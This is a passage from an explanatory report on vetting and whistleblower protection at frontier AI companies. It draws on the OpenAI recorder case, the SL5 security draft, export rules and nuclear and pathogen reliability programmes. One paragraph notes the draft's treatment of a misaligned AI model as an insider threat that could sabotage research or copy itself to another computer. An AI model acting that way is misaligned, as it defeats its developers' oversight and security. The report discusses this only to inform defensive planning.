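| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force; covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026 | Not law |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff | Employees and contractors |
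| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Breaches of EU law in the areas it covers, including the AI Act | Security gaps that could allow theft of AI, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate | Internal channels and public authorities; the public in limited cases | Federal regulators, Congress and managers |
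| Main gaps | Contractors, most other staff, the press and outside safety groups | Dangers that break no EU law | The press and outside safety groups |

SB 53 goes beyond ordinary whistleblower law by protecting employees who report a danger even if it isn't illegal. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The two employees who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack might have struggled to show that they had reason to expect anything so severe. The act also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and to give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

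Whether SB 53 would help Korbak and Balesni depends on why OpenAI dismissed them. As safety researchers, they probably count as covered employees, and the act might protect them if OpenAI dismissed them for warning managers about a catastrophic risk. The act would probably not help if OpenAI dismissed them for what they told METR or Greenblatt, because it does not protect reports to either. An employee must first show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A lawsuit could therefore force OpenAI to produce evidence it has so far kept private.

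The EU directive protects more people and lets them go public if they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody has acted in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. The European Commission's AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting channel. But an employee who thinks a lawful training run could end in disaster has no breach to report. It is also unclear how much the directive would help someone fired in San Francisco by an American company.

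The federal bill would cover employees and contractors across the United States. It would entitle a worker who suffered retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay, and would stop companies from using employment contracts to take those rights away. Congress does not seem to have passed it. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

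## How are people vetted for work on advanced AI?

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. On October 9 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

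The charge is unproven. It carries up to five years in prison, and the complaint does not allege spying (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). The complaint does allege that cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reports allegations that someone using a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife asked how to build a continuous recorder, and that OpenAI's security staff found a similar device in his bag on October 5.

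Prosecutors have since made allegations against Alfozan that go beyond the charges. They say he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for an AI venture. They also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. They have left open whether he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both.

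Judge Alex Tse had earlier kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, but granted him bail of $1 million on November 24. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

Personnel vetting means checking whether someone can be trusted with sensitive work. Prosecutors have suggested two motives in this case, money and foreign ties. Both were among the main things vetters looked for long before AI companies had secrets worth stealing.

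### What investigators look for

Much of the thinking about vetting at AI companies draws on US government security clearances. An applicant for a clearance fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, crimes and drug use. Investigators check records and interview people who know the applicant. An official then judges the results using 13 guidelines known as SEAD-4.

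Several of the guidelines concern loyalty and foreign ties. An applicant with a brother in Tehran has done nothing wrong, but the Iranian government could threaten him to pressure her. Debts matter because they can make a person easier to bribe. Honesty matters throughout the process, and an applicant who hides an old drug problem may lose the clearance for lying about it rather than for the drug use itself.

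*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a Just Security article on how AI companies could manage the risks of employing foreign staff, recommends adapting these guidelines for the most sensitive jobs. None of the 13 guidelines covers what an applicant understands about the dangers of the work.

### Matching the checks to the job

A full investigation is slow, expensive and intrusive, and most people at an AI company could do little damage with the access they have. Just Security therefore recommends graduated vetting, in which the checks become deeper as the possible harm increases:

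1. **Most employees** need only a check of their citizenship or immigration status and a search of official lists of restricted people.
2. **Employees who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests** need a review of their foreign contacts as well. These tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks.
3. **The few who could move model weights or disable a model's safeguards** need the deepest scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire and checks that continue throughout their employment.

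Employees in the middle group don't necessarily have access to the weights. But someone testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon is trying to get dangerous answers out of it, and will read any that it gives. An unreleased model also tends to be more capable than the public version and to have fewer restrictions.

Just Security's test for reviewing foreign contacts comes from the US rules on arms exports. It considers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business or financial ties there, and other conduct that suggests a risk, and nationality alone does not decide the result. If a company applied the test to everyone, an engineer who left Shanghai as a child and never went back might pass easily, while her American-born colleague who advises a Shanghai company at weekends would face more questions.

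How thorough the checks need to be also depends on whom the company wants to keep out. In 2024, RAND defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same five kinds of attacker to study how to protect research ideas. The table shows the attacker for each level and what the level would mean for staff.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | What it means for staff |
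|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security habits |
| 2 | Skilled attackers looking for easy targets | Ordinary good practice |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | A formal programme to detect insider threats |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Vetting to government standards, and limits on travel and communication |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | The same kinds of measure, with stricter separation between projects |

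An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access causes harm, on purpose or through carelessness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who thought that even the weakest attackers could often get secrets through people rather than computers. Vetting can't remove all of this risk, because a loyal employee with no debts may still talk too freely at a conference.

### The draft standard for level 5

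The most detailed plan for vetting AI staff comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from frontier companies. The group wants these companies to be able to reach security level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), first published as a draft in March, is meant to protect against an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

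The draft assigns every job to one of five tiers. Staff in every tier fill in a private version of Standard Form 86, which the company checks using sources that a private employer can lawfully consult. The requirements then increase with access.

| Tier | Checks and monitoring | What staff agree to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
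| 3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Giving notice of travel, and needing a second person's approval for critical operations |
| 5 | Interviews, and intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems | Special rules for people who handle model weights, and restrictions after they leave |

The company would rescreen staff in the lowest tier every 18 months and those in the highest every 13 months. It would also rescreen anyone who moved to a more sensitive job or whose behaviour caused concern. Repeat checks matter because someone who has nothing to hide when hired may run into debt or receive an offer from a foreign government a year later.

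Only people in the top tier could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. This two-person rule works even if the company has misjudged one of them, because a thief would need an accomplice or an inattentive colleague.

Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting has limits. A company can't search intelligence files, and someone who lies to an employer usually risks only the job, whereas lying on the government's form is a federal crime. Their draft therefore leaves open whether any company could reach level 5 without the government's help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national programme to reach that level, which would include personnel security.

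The draft builds on a US government catalogue of security controls, which includes advice on spotting insiders before they do harm. According to the catalogue, some insiders show a pattern of disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues before committing crimes, and personnel records can help a company decide whom to watch. This is awkward for an AI company because a safety researcher who keeps telling managers that a project is dangerous may end up with a similar record. The catalogue advises involving lawyers to keep the monitoring legal, but lawyers may be no better than anyone else at telling a worried employee from a disloyal one.

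The draft also counts a misaligned AI model as an insider threat, since a model might sabotage research or copy itself to another computer. It leaves measures designed for that threat to later versions. Background checks would not help against a model, but many of the draft's other defences against spies would, including isolated networks and limits on how fast data can leave a building.

### Europe's code and what companies disclose

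The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers insiders. According to the European Commission, its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Companies that sign must specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the first of the code's four requirements for dealing with insiders is background checks on employees and contractors who have or might get access to unreleased model weights.

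The code also calls for regular inspections of data centres and other sensitive workplaces, to look for people and devices that shouldn't be there. Such an inspection could find a hidden recorder regardless of who planted it. But the requirement applies to places that give access to model weights, and an executive conference room may not be one of them.

A few years ago, background checks were mainly a recommendation. In a 2023 survey by the think tank GovAI, 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society agreed on average that companies trying to build AGI should run rigorous background checks on directors, senior executives and key employees. They agreed on average with all 50 practices in the survey, so this doesn't show that they considered vetting especially important.

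By May 2025 most frontier companies were between levels 2 and 3, according to *Security* (2025), a talk by one of the task force's leaders. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have since contributed to the SL5 draft, though this does not commit either company to following it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that even current best practice at AI companies falls short of level 5.

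The companies have also been hiring former intelligence and counterintelligence officers. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), sits on OpenAI's board. David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, is a member of Anthropic's advisory council on national security.

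Changes to the buildings are easier to see. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in parts of its offices. Meta keeps its superintelligence team in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. In a filing before its stock market listing, it warned investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure employees after they join.

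These disclosures show that the companies take espionage seriously, but not how thorough their vetting is. None of the leading developers seems to have published its vetting questions, the share of applicants who fail, or how a rejected applicant can correct a mistake. The former intelligence officers they hire know a great deal about disloyalty, but may know much less about how an AI system could go wrong, which their old jobs didn't require them to understand.

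### When showing someone a file counts as an export

Governments can restrict who works on a technology even when the employer trusts them. The United States does this mostly through export law. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country counts as an export to that person's country of nationality, which lawyers call a deemed export. US citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum do not count as foreign persons.

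Suppose a French researcher with a work visa looks at a controlled chip design on a colleague's screen in San Francisco. US law treats this as the company exporting the design to France. If that export needs a licence, the company has to get one before the researcher sees the design.

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have worked under this rule for decades. They use technology control plans, which are written procedures that specify who may see what. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers the rule, looks for six elements in such a plan: commitment from management, physical security, information security, screening of staff, training, and regular self-evaluation.

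This system is hard to apply to frontier AI. An ordinary company can record who opened each controlled file, but an AI model can produce controlled information that nobody stored in a file. A researcher might not know that an answer falls under export law until it appears. Just Security therefore recommends that AI companies record their staff's prompts to internal models and the models' responses.

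Each licence covers only one person. The company submits the person's résumé, officials judge the risk that the technology will end up somewhere it shouldn't, and the employee has to stay away from the controlled work until they decide. Some technology can be shared with citizens of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception exists for citizens of China, the largest source of leading AI researchers trained abroad.

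The separate rules for military technology are stricter, because the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. Just Security suggests that companies will probably have to keep these employees away from tests designed to draw out information about weapons, but not from advanced models in general. This is a sensible compromise for protecting secrets, but it is bad for safety, because such tests are among the best ways for staff to see for themselves how people could misuse a model.

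### The order that locked out Anthropic's own staff

On June 12, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off access for its own foreign employees, some of whom had presumably helped to build the models.

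The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls the episode a nineteen-day shutdown. The settlement covered only those two models, so the government could issue a similar order for another model or company.

The order applied to employees regardless of what they had done or knew. An alignment researcher on a work visa, with a spotless record and years of experience in finding dangerous behaviour, lost access to the models just as a stranger abroad did, while an American hired the week before could keep working. If the ban had lasted, Anthropic would have had to study its most capable models without some of its staff, including any foreign researchers who worked on making them safe.

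Just Security, citing The Information, writes that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models altogether. The industry objected, and an executive order that President Trump issued that month did not include the idea.

### Help from the government

A week before the order to Anthropic, the same administration had offered AI companies help with vetting. Under National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and the Pentagon must work with any company that wants help in protecting the most advanced models. The help it listed included "assisting with personnel vetting."

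The government could search records that no private company can see, then tell the company whether to give someone access without revealing secret information. But the employee and the company might not learn the reason for the decision, so a mistake would be hard to correct. Someone might lose a job because investigators had confused her with another person of the same name. People who apply for government clearances can usually appeal, and a fair version of this scheme would need a similar process.

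Under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that orders an investigative report on a job applicant from an outside firm must disclose what the inquiry covers, get the applicant's written permission and give them the right to request a copy. Most frontier AI companies in the United States have their headquarters in California.

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these disclosure requirements can prevent companies from checking applicants for foreign influence. A real spy who received the investigators' report would learn what they knew and perhaps how they had found out. Just Security proposes that Congress override the disclosure rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and keep the law's other protections. The effect would depend largely on how narrowly Congress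 defined those jobs, since companies would have an incentive to classify as many as possible as sensitive.

Congress has shown some interest in tying AI work more closely to the security clearance system. A 2025 intelligence bill included a mandate for an "AI Security Playbook" on insider threats, clearance decisions and the protection of model weights, according to ClearanceJobs, a website for people who hold clearances.

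The government has also reportedly tried to influence who does cryptography research at AI companies. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and to confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The request came after the companies discovered weaknesses in encryption now in use. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

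A small team makes leaks less likely and easier to trace, but fewer people can notice an error or object to where the research is going. It is unclear from the reported request how the team's members would be chosen, or whether they would need to know anything about AI safety.

### What excluding foreign researchers would cost

Foreigners and immigrants do much of the leading AI research in the United States. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which found that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

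A ban on foreign staff would affect fewer people than the 70% figure includes. That figure also covers Americans who studied abroad and immigrants who have since become citizens or permanent residents, none of whom are foreign persons under export law. AI companies don't publish how many employees would lose access. Researchers on work visas might still be hard to replace, and even permanent residents might wonder whether the rules would change again.

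Just Security argues that excluding these people would drive them to foreign competitors, especially in China. The Chinese government uses programmes such as Qiming to recruit researchers from abroad, including some with no previous connection to China. President Xi Jinping has set a goal for China to have a competitive advantage in attracting talent by 2035.

China also restricts its own AI staff, but the known restrictions are mostly meant to stop knowledge from leaving with them. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Such restrictions may prevent leaks, but they also give ambitious researchers a reason to work elsewhere. Opponents of exclusion expect it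 to have the same effect in the United States.

Supporters of exclusion can make a serious case. China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and the authorities can pressure relatives who still live there. An employee who is loyal when hired may therefore give in to such pressure later. Private employers will have difficulty noticing this, and nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model's weights.

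This argument is strongest for the few jobs with direct access to the weights. It is much weaker when applied to a whole company, where most foreign employees could take little of value and many do useful work. Nationality is also a crude guide to risk, because a foreign government can bribe an American too.

In the race model from the second section, the leading team's lead over the next team limits how many precautions it can take. That lead would shrink if the team's weights were stolen or its best researchers left for a rival. A strict rule on nationality therefore makes the leader safer only if the theft it prevents would have shrunk the lead more than the departures it causes. Nobody has published a credible estimate of either effect.

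## Does vetting keep dangerous people out?

AI companies are adopting vetting methods that the US government has used for decades on people who handle nuclear weapons and, since the anthrax attacks of 2001, on scientists who work with dangerous pathogens. Officials in those fields have learned a good deal about how to run the checks but surprisingly little about how many dangerous people the checks stop.

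### How reliability programmes work

A personnel reliability programme goes further than a security clearance by judging whether a person is stable, sober and dependable enough for a job in which one betrayal could kill many people. The checks continue as long as the person holds the job.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) makes a certifying official responsible for judging each candidate for nuclear weapons work. The official reads the candidate's security investigation and personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. Medical staff review the candidate's health records and arrange a mental health consultation if they see a need, and drug tests are mandatory. Once in the programme, people must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. The official can suspend someone for up to a year, or withdraw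 certification if a second official agrees.

The Department of Energy has a similar scheme, the Human Reliability Program, for people who work with nuclear explosives and bomb materials. According to its guide, *What Is the HRP?*, they must be recertified every year, with a medical assessment and an interview with a psychologist, plus a written psychological test every third year. Staff must report worrying behaviour in colleagues, such as threats of violence, money trouble, absenteeism or moodiness. If there is credible evidence of a problem, a supervisor must stop the person's work immediately and give written reasons within 24 hours. The removal is a precaution and doesn't in itself mean losing pay, which presumably makes it easier to report a friend.

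The rules for pathogens became much stricter after someone posted anthrax spores to several people in 2001, infecting 22 people and killing five. Anyone who needs unescorted access to certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, must now pass a check of criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), a rule from the US health department, also requires laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents to assess staff before giving them access and monitor them afterwards. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests checking work history, references and criminal records, and asking about attitudes to biosafety. Asking about those attitudes is the closest any of these programmes comes to testing whether someone takes the danger seriously.

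### Is there evidence that the checks work?

In 2008 the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters had come from a scientist at an Army laboratory. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity how to make sure that people with access to select agents were reliable. One option was a national personnel reliability programme like the nuclear ones. The board's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) advised against it. The board had found little evidence that checks beyond those already in place could identify a dangerous insider.

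The board reviewed the usual checks. Psychological tests often detect major mental illness, but detecting malicious intent seemed extremely difficult, if not impossible. Medical examinations help to keep staff safe, but nothing suggested that they stop insiders. Credit checks were "essentially meaningless" for a workforce that ranged from graduate students to tenured professors, because nobody had an objective way to judge people's reliability from their debts.

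The board also thought a national programme could do harm. Talented young scientists might choose a field with fewer intrusions, and those who stayed might become isolated from other researchers, which could make an insider attack more likely. The board preferred to strengthen the existing database check and rely on laboratory leaders who know their staff well.

This doesn't show that reliability programmes fail. Attacks by insiders are so rare that a study would need an enormous number of people to detect any effect. The FBI had not briefed the board on what the anthrax investigation revealed about personnel checks, although that case had prompted much of the concern. The board also had no better evidence for its preferred remedy, engaged leadership, than for the checks it criticised. It chose that remedy because the people it consulted kept recommending it.

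Rejection rates don't show whether vetting works either. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) reports that the government had rejected 192 of 31,349 applicants for access to select agents, or 0.6%. Nobody knew how many dangerous people had applied, so the low rate could mean that the check was too lenient or that laboratories had already turned away unsuitable candidates. Appeals could correct only factual errors, yet 22 of the 192 rejected applicants won theirs, so at least one rejection in nine was a mistake.

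The evidence has improved only a little since then. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research and interviewed nine specialists for a Pentagon report, *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*. They found solid evidence that some traits, such as narcissism and a tendency to hold grievances, go with a higher risk of insider attacks. But they considered it premature to screen every applicant, partly because people who want a job are likely to misrepresent themselves. All nine specialists favoured screening more applicants, starting with the most sensitive jobs. *SoK*, a systematic review by Saddiqa and Ruohonen (2025), still found psychological research on insider threats underdeveloped.

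Some advice to AI companies doesn't reflect these doubts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends looking at applicants' finances, foreign contacts, criminal history, drug and alcohol use, and behaviour on social media. Any of these checks could reveal something important about a particular person, but NSABB's objection to credit checks applies to most of them. A company still has to decide how much debt, or how many friends abroad, is too much.

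### Fuchs, Oppenheimer and Ivins

Vetting can clear someone dangerous or exclude someone who is not. The history of nuclear weapons has a famous example of each error.

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist who fled to Britain in 1933. MI5, the British security service, had a report of his politics but cleared him in 1941 for secret work on the atomic bomb. He was soon passing information to the Soviet Union. When he joined the Manhattan Project with a British team in late 1943, American officials relied on the British clearance. From Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He went undetected until 1949, when decoded Soviet messages pointed to him, and he confessed the following January.

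Fuchs spied out of conviction, so a check of his debts would have found nothing. MI5 had a relevant clue, but British officials needed physicists and judged the risk acceptable, so better information would not necessarily have kept him out.

Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, also had Communist friends and relatives. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had him cleared in 1943 over the objections of security officers. In 1949 Oppenheimer chaired a committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. After a hearing, a three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because the majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission agreed by four votes to one in June 1954, citing his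 character and associations.

There was some real evidence against Oppenheimer, who admitted lying to security officers during the war about an attempt to get information for the Soviet Union. But the government already knew this when it renewed his clearance in 1947. Between then and the 1954 decision against him, he gave unwelcome advice and the political climate became much harsher. In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated that decision because the process had been unfair and had broken the Atomic Energy Commission's own rules.

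By then the decision had stood for 68 years, and Oppenheimer had been dead for 55. The government had lost an adviser who understood the weapons as well as anyone. An AI company could make the same error if its security staff treated opposition to a project as a sign of disloyalty.

Bruce Ivins is harder to classify, because no court ever decided whether he was guilty. The FBI blamed the anthrax letters on Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on vaccines at the Army's laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland, for more than two decades. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

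Investigators traced the spores to a flask in his care and found that he had spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the mailings. But other people had access to the flask, and some former colleagues doubted that he could have made the powder unnoticed. In 2011 a National Research Council committee concluded that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but could not by itself establish where the spores came from.

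A separate panel, which had a judge's permission to read Ivins's psychiatric records, found the FBI's conclusion persuasive. It thought his history should have disqualified him from a clearance, and that the Army could have discovered it by asking for his records. Vetting failed badly if Ivins was guilty, but if he was innocent, a history of mental illness helped make the wrong man look guilty. The National Research Council quotes a review that found mental illness is no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population, so a programme that screens mainly for mental illness would miss most of them. The Pentagon tightened its rules for military laboratories in response to the anthrax investigation, as *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* recounts.

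### Why most of the people a good test flags are harmless

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom are dangerous, and a test that catches 90% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, the test flags 4.5 of the 5 dangerous people and about 250 of the other 4,995. Less than 2% of the roughly 254 people flagged are dangerous.

Someone the test flags is about 18 times as likely to be dangerous as a colleague chosen at random, which is a good reason to look more closely. But if the company dismissed everyone it flagged, it would lose 5% of its harmless staff, including people it might never replace.

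Making the test stricter or more lenient only exchanges one error for the other. The National Research Council gives an example from an earlier study of lie detectors, with 10 spies among 10,000 government employees:

| How examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To spare loyal employees | 2 | about 40 | 8 |

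Combining several checks works better, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes. The next table uses the same company of 5,000 staff and assumes that the company acts only against people whom every check flags. It also assumes that each check is as accurate as the original test and that the checks' errors are independent.

| Number of checks | Dangerous people flagged, out of 5 | Others flagged, out of 4,995 | Share of those flagged who are dangerous |
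|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 250 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 4.1 | 12 | 24% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 85% |

With three checks, hardly anyone is wrongly excluded, but the company misses more than a quarter of the dangerous people. Real checks also overlap. If an engineer has a brother in Tehran, the records investigator, the interviewer and the person who reads her questionnaire may all worry about her for that same reason.

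Limiting access helps because it doesn't require identifying who is dangerous. If only 50 of the 5,000 staff can copy the model weights, and dangerous people are no more likely than others to hold those jobs, the chance that any of the 50 is dangerous is about 5%. The same test would wrongly flag two or three of them, few enough for investigators to examine each case properly. The two-person rule in the draft SL5 standard would help further, because the chance that two randomly chosen employees are both dangerous is about 1 in 1.25 million.

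These figures are too optimistic, because a spy would try to get one of the 50 jobs and might recruit a colleague. But the limits still protect the company against people its tests have missed. The Department of Energy similarly requires managers to consider, before they add a job to its Human Reliability Program, whether tighter physical or administrative controls would be enough, and to use them if practical. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* also recommends combining screening with limits on access and confidential reporting. It warns that too much surveillance can discourage staff from reporting concerns or their own errors.

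### How trusted people become a risk

Entry checks can also miss people who become dangerous later. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) says that most known insiders turned against their organisations only after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Martin used to run the British government agency that advises on protection against such threats.

If four of the five dangerous people in the example became dangerous only after the company hired them, an entry test that catches 90% of dangerous applicants would stop only 0.9 of the five on average, or 18%. Martin and Mercer therefore distinguish checks made before an organisation trusts someone from measures that continue afterwards, such as monitoring and confidential reporting. Both depend on good management and a healthy culture.

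Governments often wait years before vetting a clearance holder again. In *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Martin points out that the standard British clearance needs a formal review only every ten years, and the highest level every seven. A holder can divorce, go bankrupt or change political beliefs between formal reviews.

A model that Baweja and colleagues describe, the critical pathway, explains how such changes can lead to an attack. It has four parts:

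1. The person has some predisposition, such as a personality disorder or poor social skills.
2. A stressful event, for example a divorce or a missed promotion, makes matters worse.
3. The person starts behaving in ways that worry colleagues.
4. The organisation ignores the behaviour or handles it badly.

Most people with the predispositions never harm anyone, and the model describes past cases rather than predicting new ones. It is still useful because it shows several points where a manager could step in, often by helping. For example, lending money to someone in debt may work better than investigating them.

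Spies' motives also change over time. The National Research Council cites a study of about 170 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. Money was the only motive for 74% of those who began in the 1980s but for 7% of those who began in 1990 or later, while divided loyalties became much more common. The later group was very small, since that 7% was one person. Still, vetters who had learned from the cases of the 1980s to look for debts would have been looking for the wrong thing.

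Colleagues are often better placed than investigators to notice a change. According to the National Research Council, people rarely act on impulse and usually give signs beforehand, but others tend to miss the signs without training. The signs are also much easier to recognise afterwards. Many people become moody or work odd hours, so a list of warning signs will flag a lot of harmless colleagues, just as the test did. Martin thinks some published lists are little more than guesswork.

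American airline pilots have found a way to make reporting less threatening. Their union runs a committee of trained volunteers who talk to a pilot whose colleagues think stress or a personal conflict has made him unfit to fly. The committee is independent of management, keeps no written records and can refer him to a mental health specialist. This works when the pilot wants help, but it would work less well for a spy, who might use the conversation to find out what colleagues suspect.

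### The case for vetting

Much of the benefit of vetting may come from deterring dangerous people from applying. A spy who expects investigators to interview former colleagues may decide not to apply, and so may someone with a history of theft. An inaccurate check can still deter people if they believe it is accurate. The National Research Council accepted in its study of lie detectors that they might deter risky applicants and prompt confessions, even though they are unreliable at detecting lies.

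Vetting also makes infiltration harder and riskier. Suppose a foreign intelligence service sends one agent after another to apply to an AI company, and entry checks stop 90% of them. The service will need ten attempts on average to place one agent, and each failure could expose a trained officer and alert the company. It might bribe an existing employee instead.

Most known insiders turned after joining, perhaps partly because vetting stops or deters most infiltrators, leaving mainly people who were honest when they were hired. If so, the finding is a sign that entry checks work, and a company that dropped them because of it might see infiltration rise. The figures could also undercount infiltrators, who may be better at hiding than insiders who turned later. Martin and Mercer write that the best insiders "may never be found".

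Vetting's successes are hard to count because nobody records a spy's decision not to apply, while its failures become scandals. This is a fair defence of vetting, but supporters could use it to justify any check, however intrusive.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reasonably suggests that AI developers include their vetting of employees in the evidence that a model is safe to use internally, while acknowledging that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk from insiders. It also counts a low number of flagged employees as reassuring, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a careless vetting team would also flag few people.

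Vetting can even increase the danger if people trust it too much. The National Research Council repeats a warning from organisational psychologists about a company that starts testing applicants for honesty, decides it no longer needs its security cameras, and ends up with more theft. American officials similarly accepted Britain's clearance of Fuchs instead of investigating him themselves.

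## Should an understanding of the danger be a condition for working on AI?

Vetting doesn't test what people know about the danger, so some want AI projects to select staff for their understanding of it as well. Their proposals range from a compulsory course to a licence required to work on frontier AI.

Yudkowsky has suggested starting a new organisation of researchers who have passed a screening. That might be easier than changing the outlook of thousands of people at an existing company. It also fits his standard for an adequate project, in which everyone expects alignment to be extremely hard. But the new organisation would start far behind its rivals, and somebody would have to decide who passes.

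### Hiring for values

Anthropic's hiring is the best-documented attempt by a frontier company to do something similar. The company's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists seven principles for staff. One, "Hold light and shade", is to keep in mind both the unprecedented risks and unprecedented benefits of AI. Another is to put the company's mission first, as "the final arbiter in our decisions". About half of the technical staff had no machine learning experience before they joined.

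Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a milder version, perhaps because interviewers work from suggestions rather than a fixed script. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), the interviewer can come from any department and can veto someone who did well in all the technical interviews. Candidates who talk about the everyday faults of AI products but not the largest risks are unlikely to pass.

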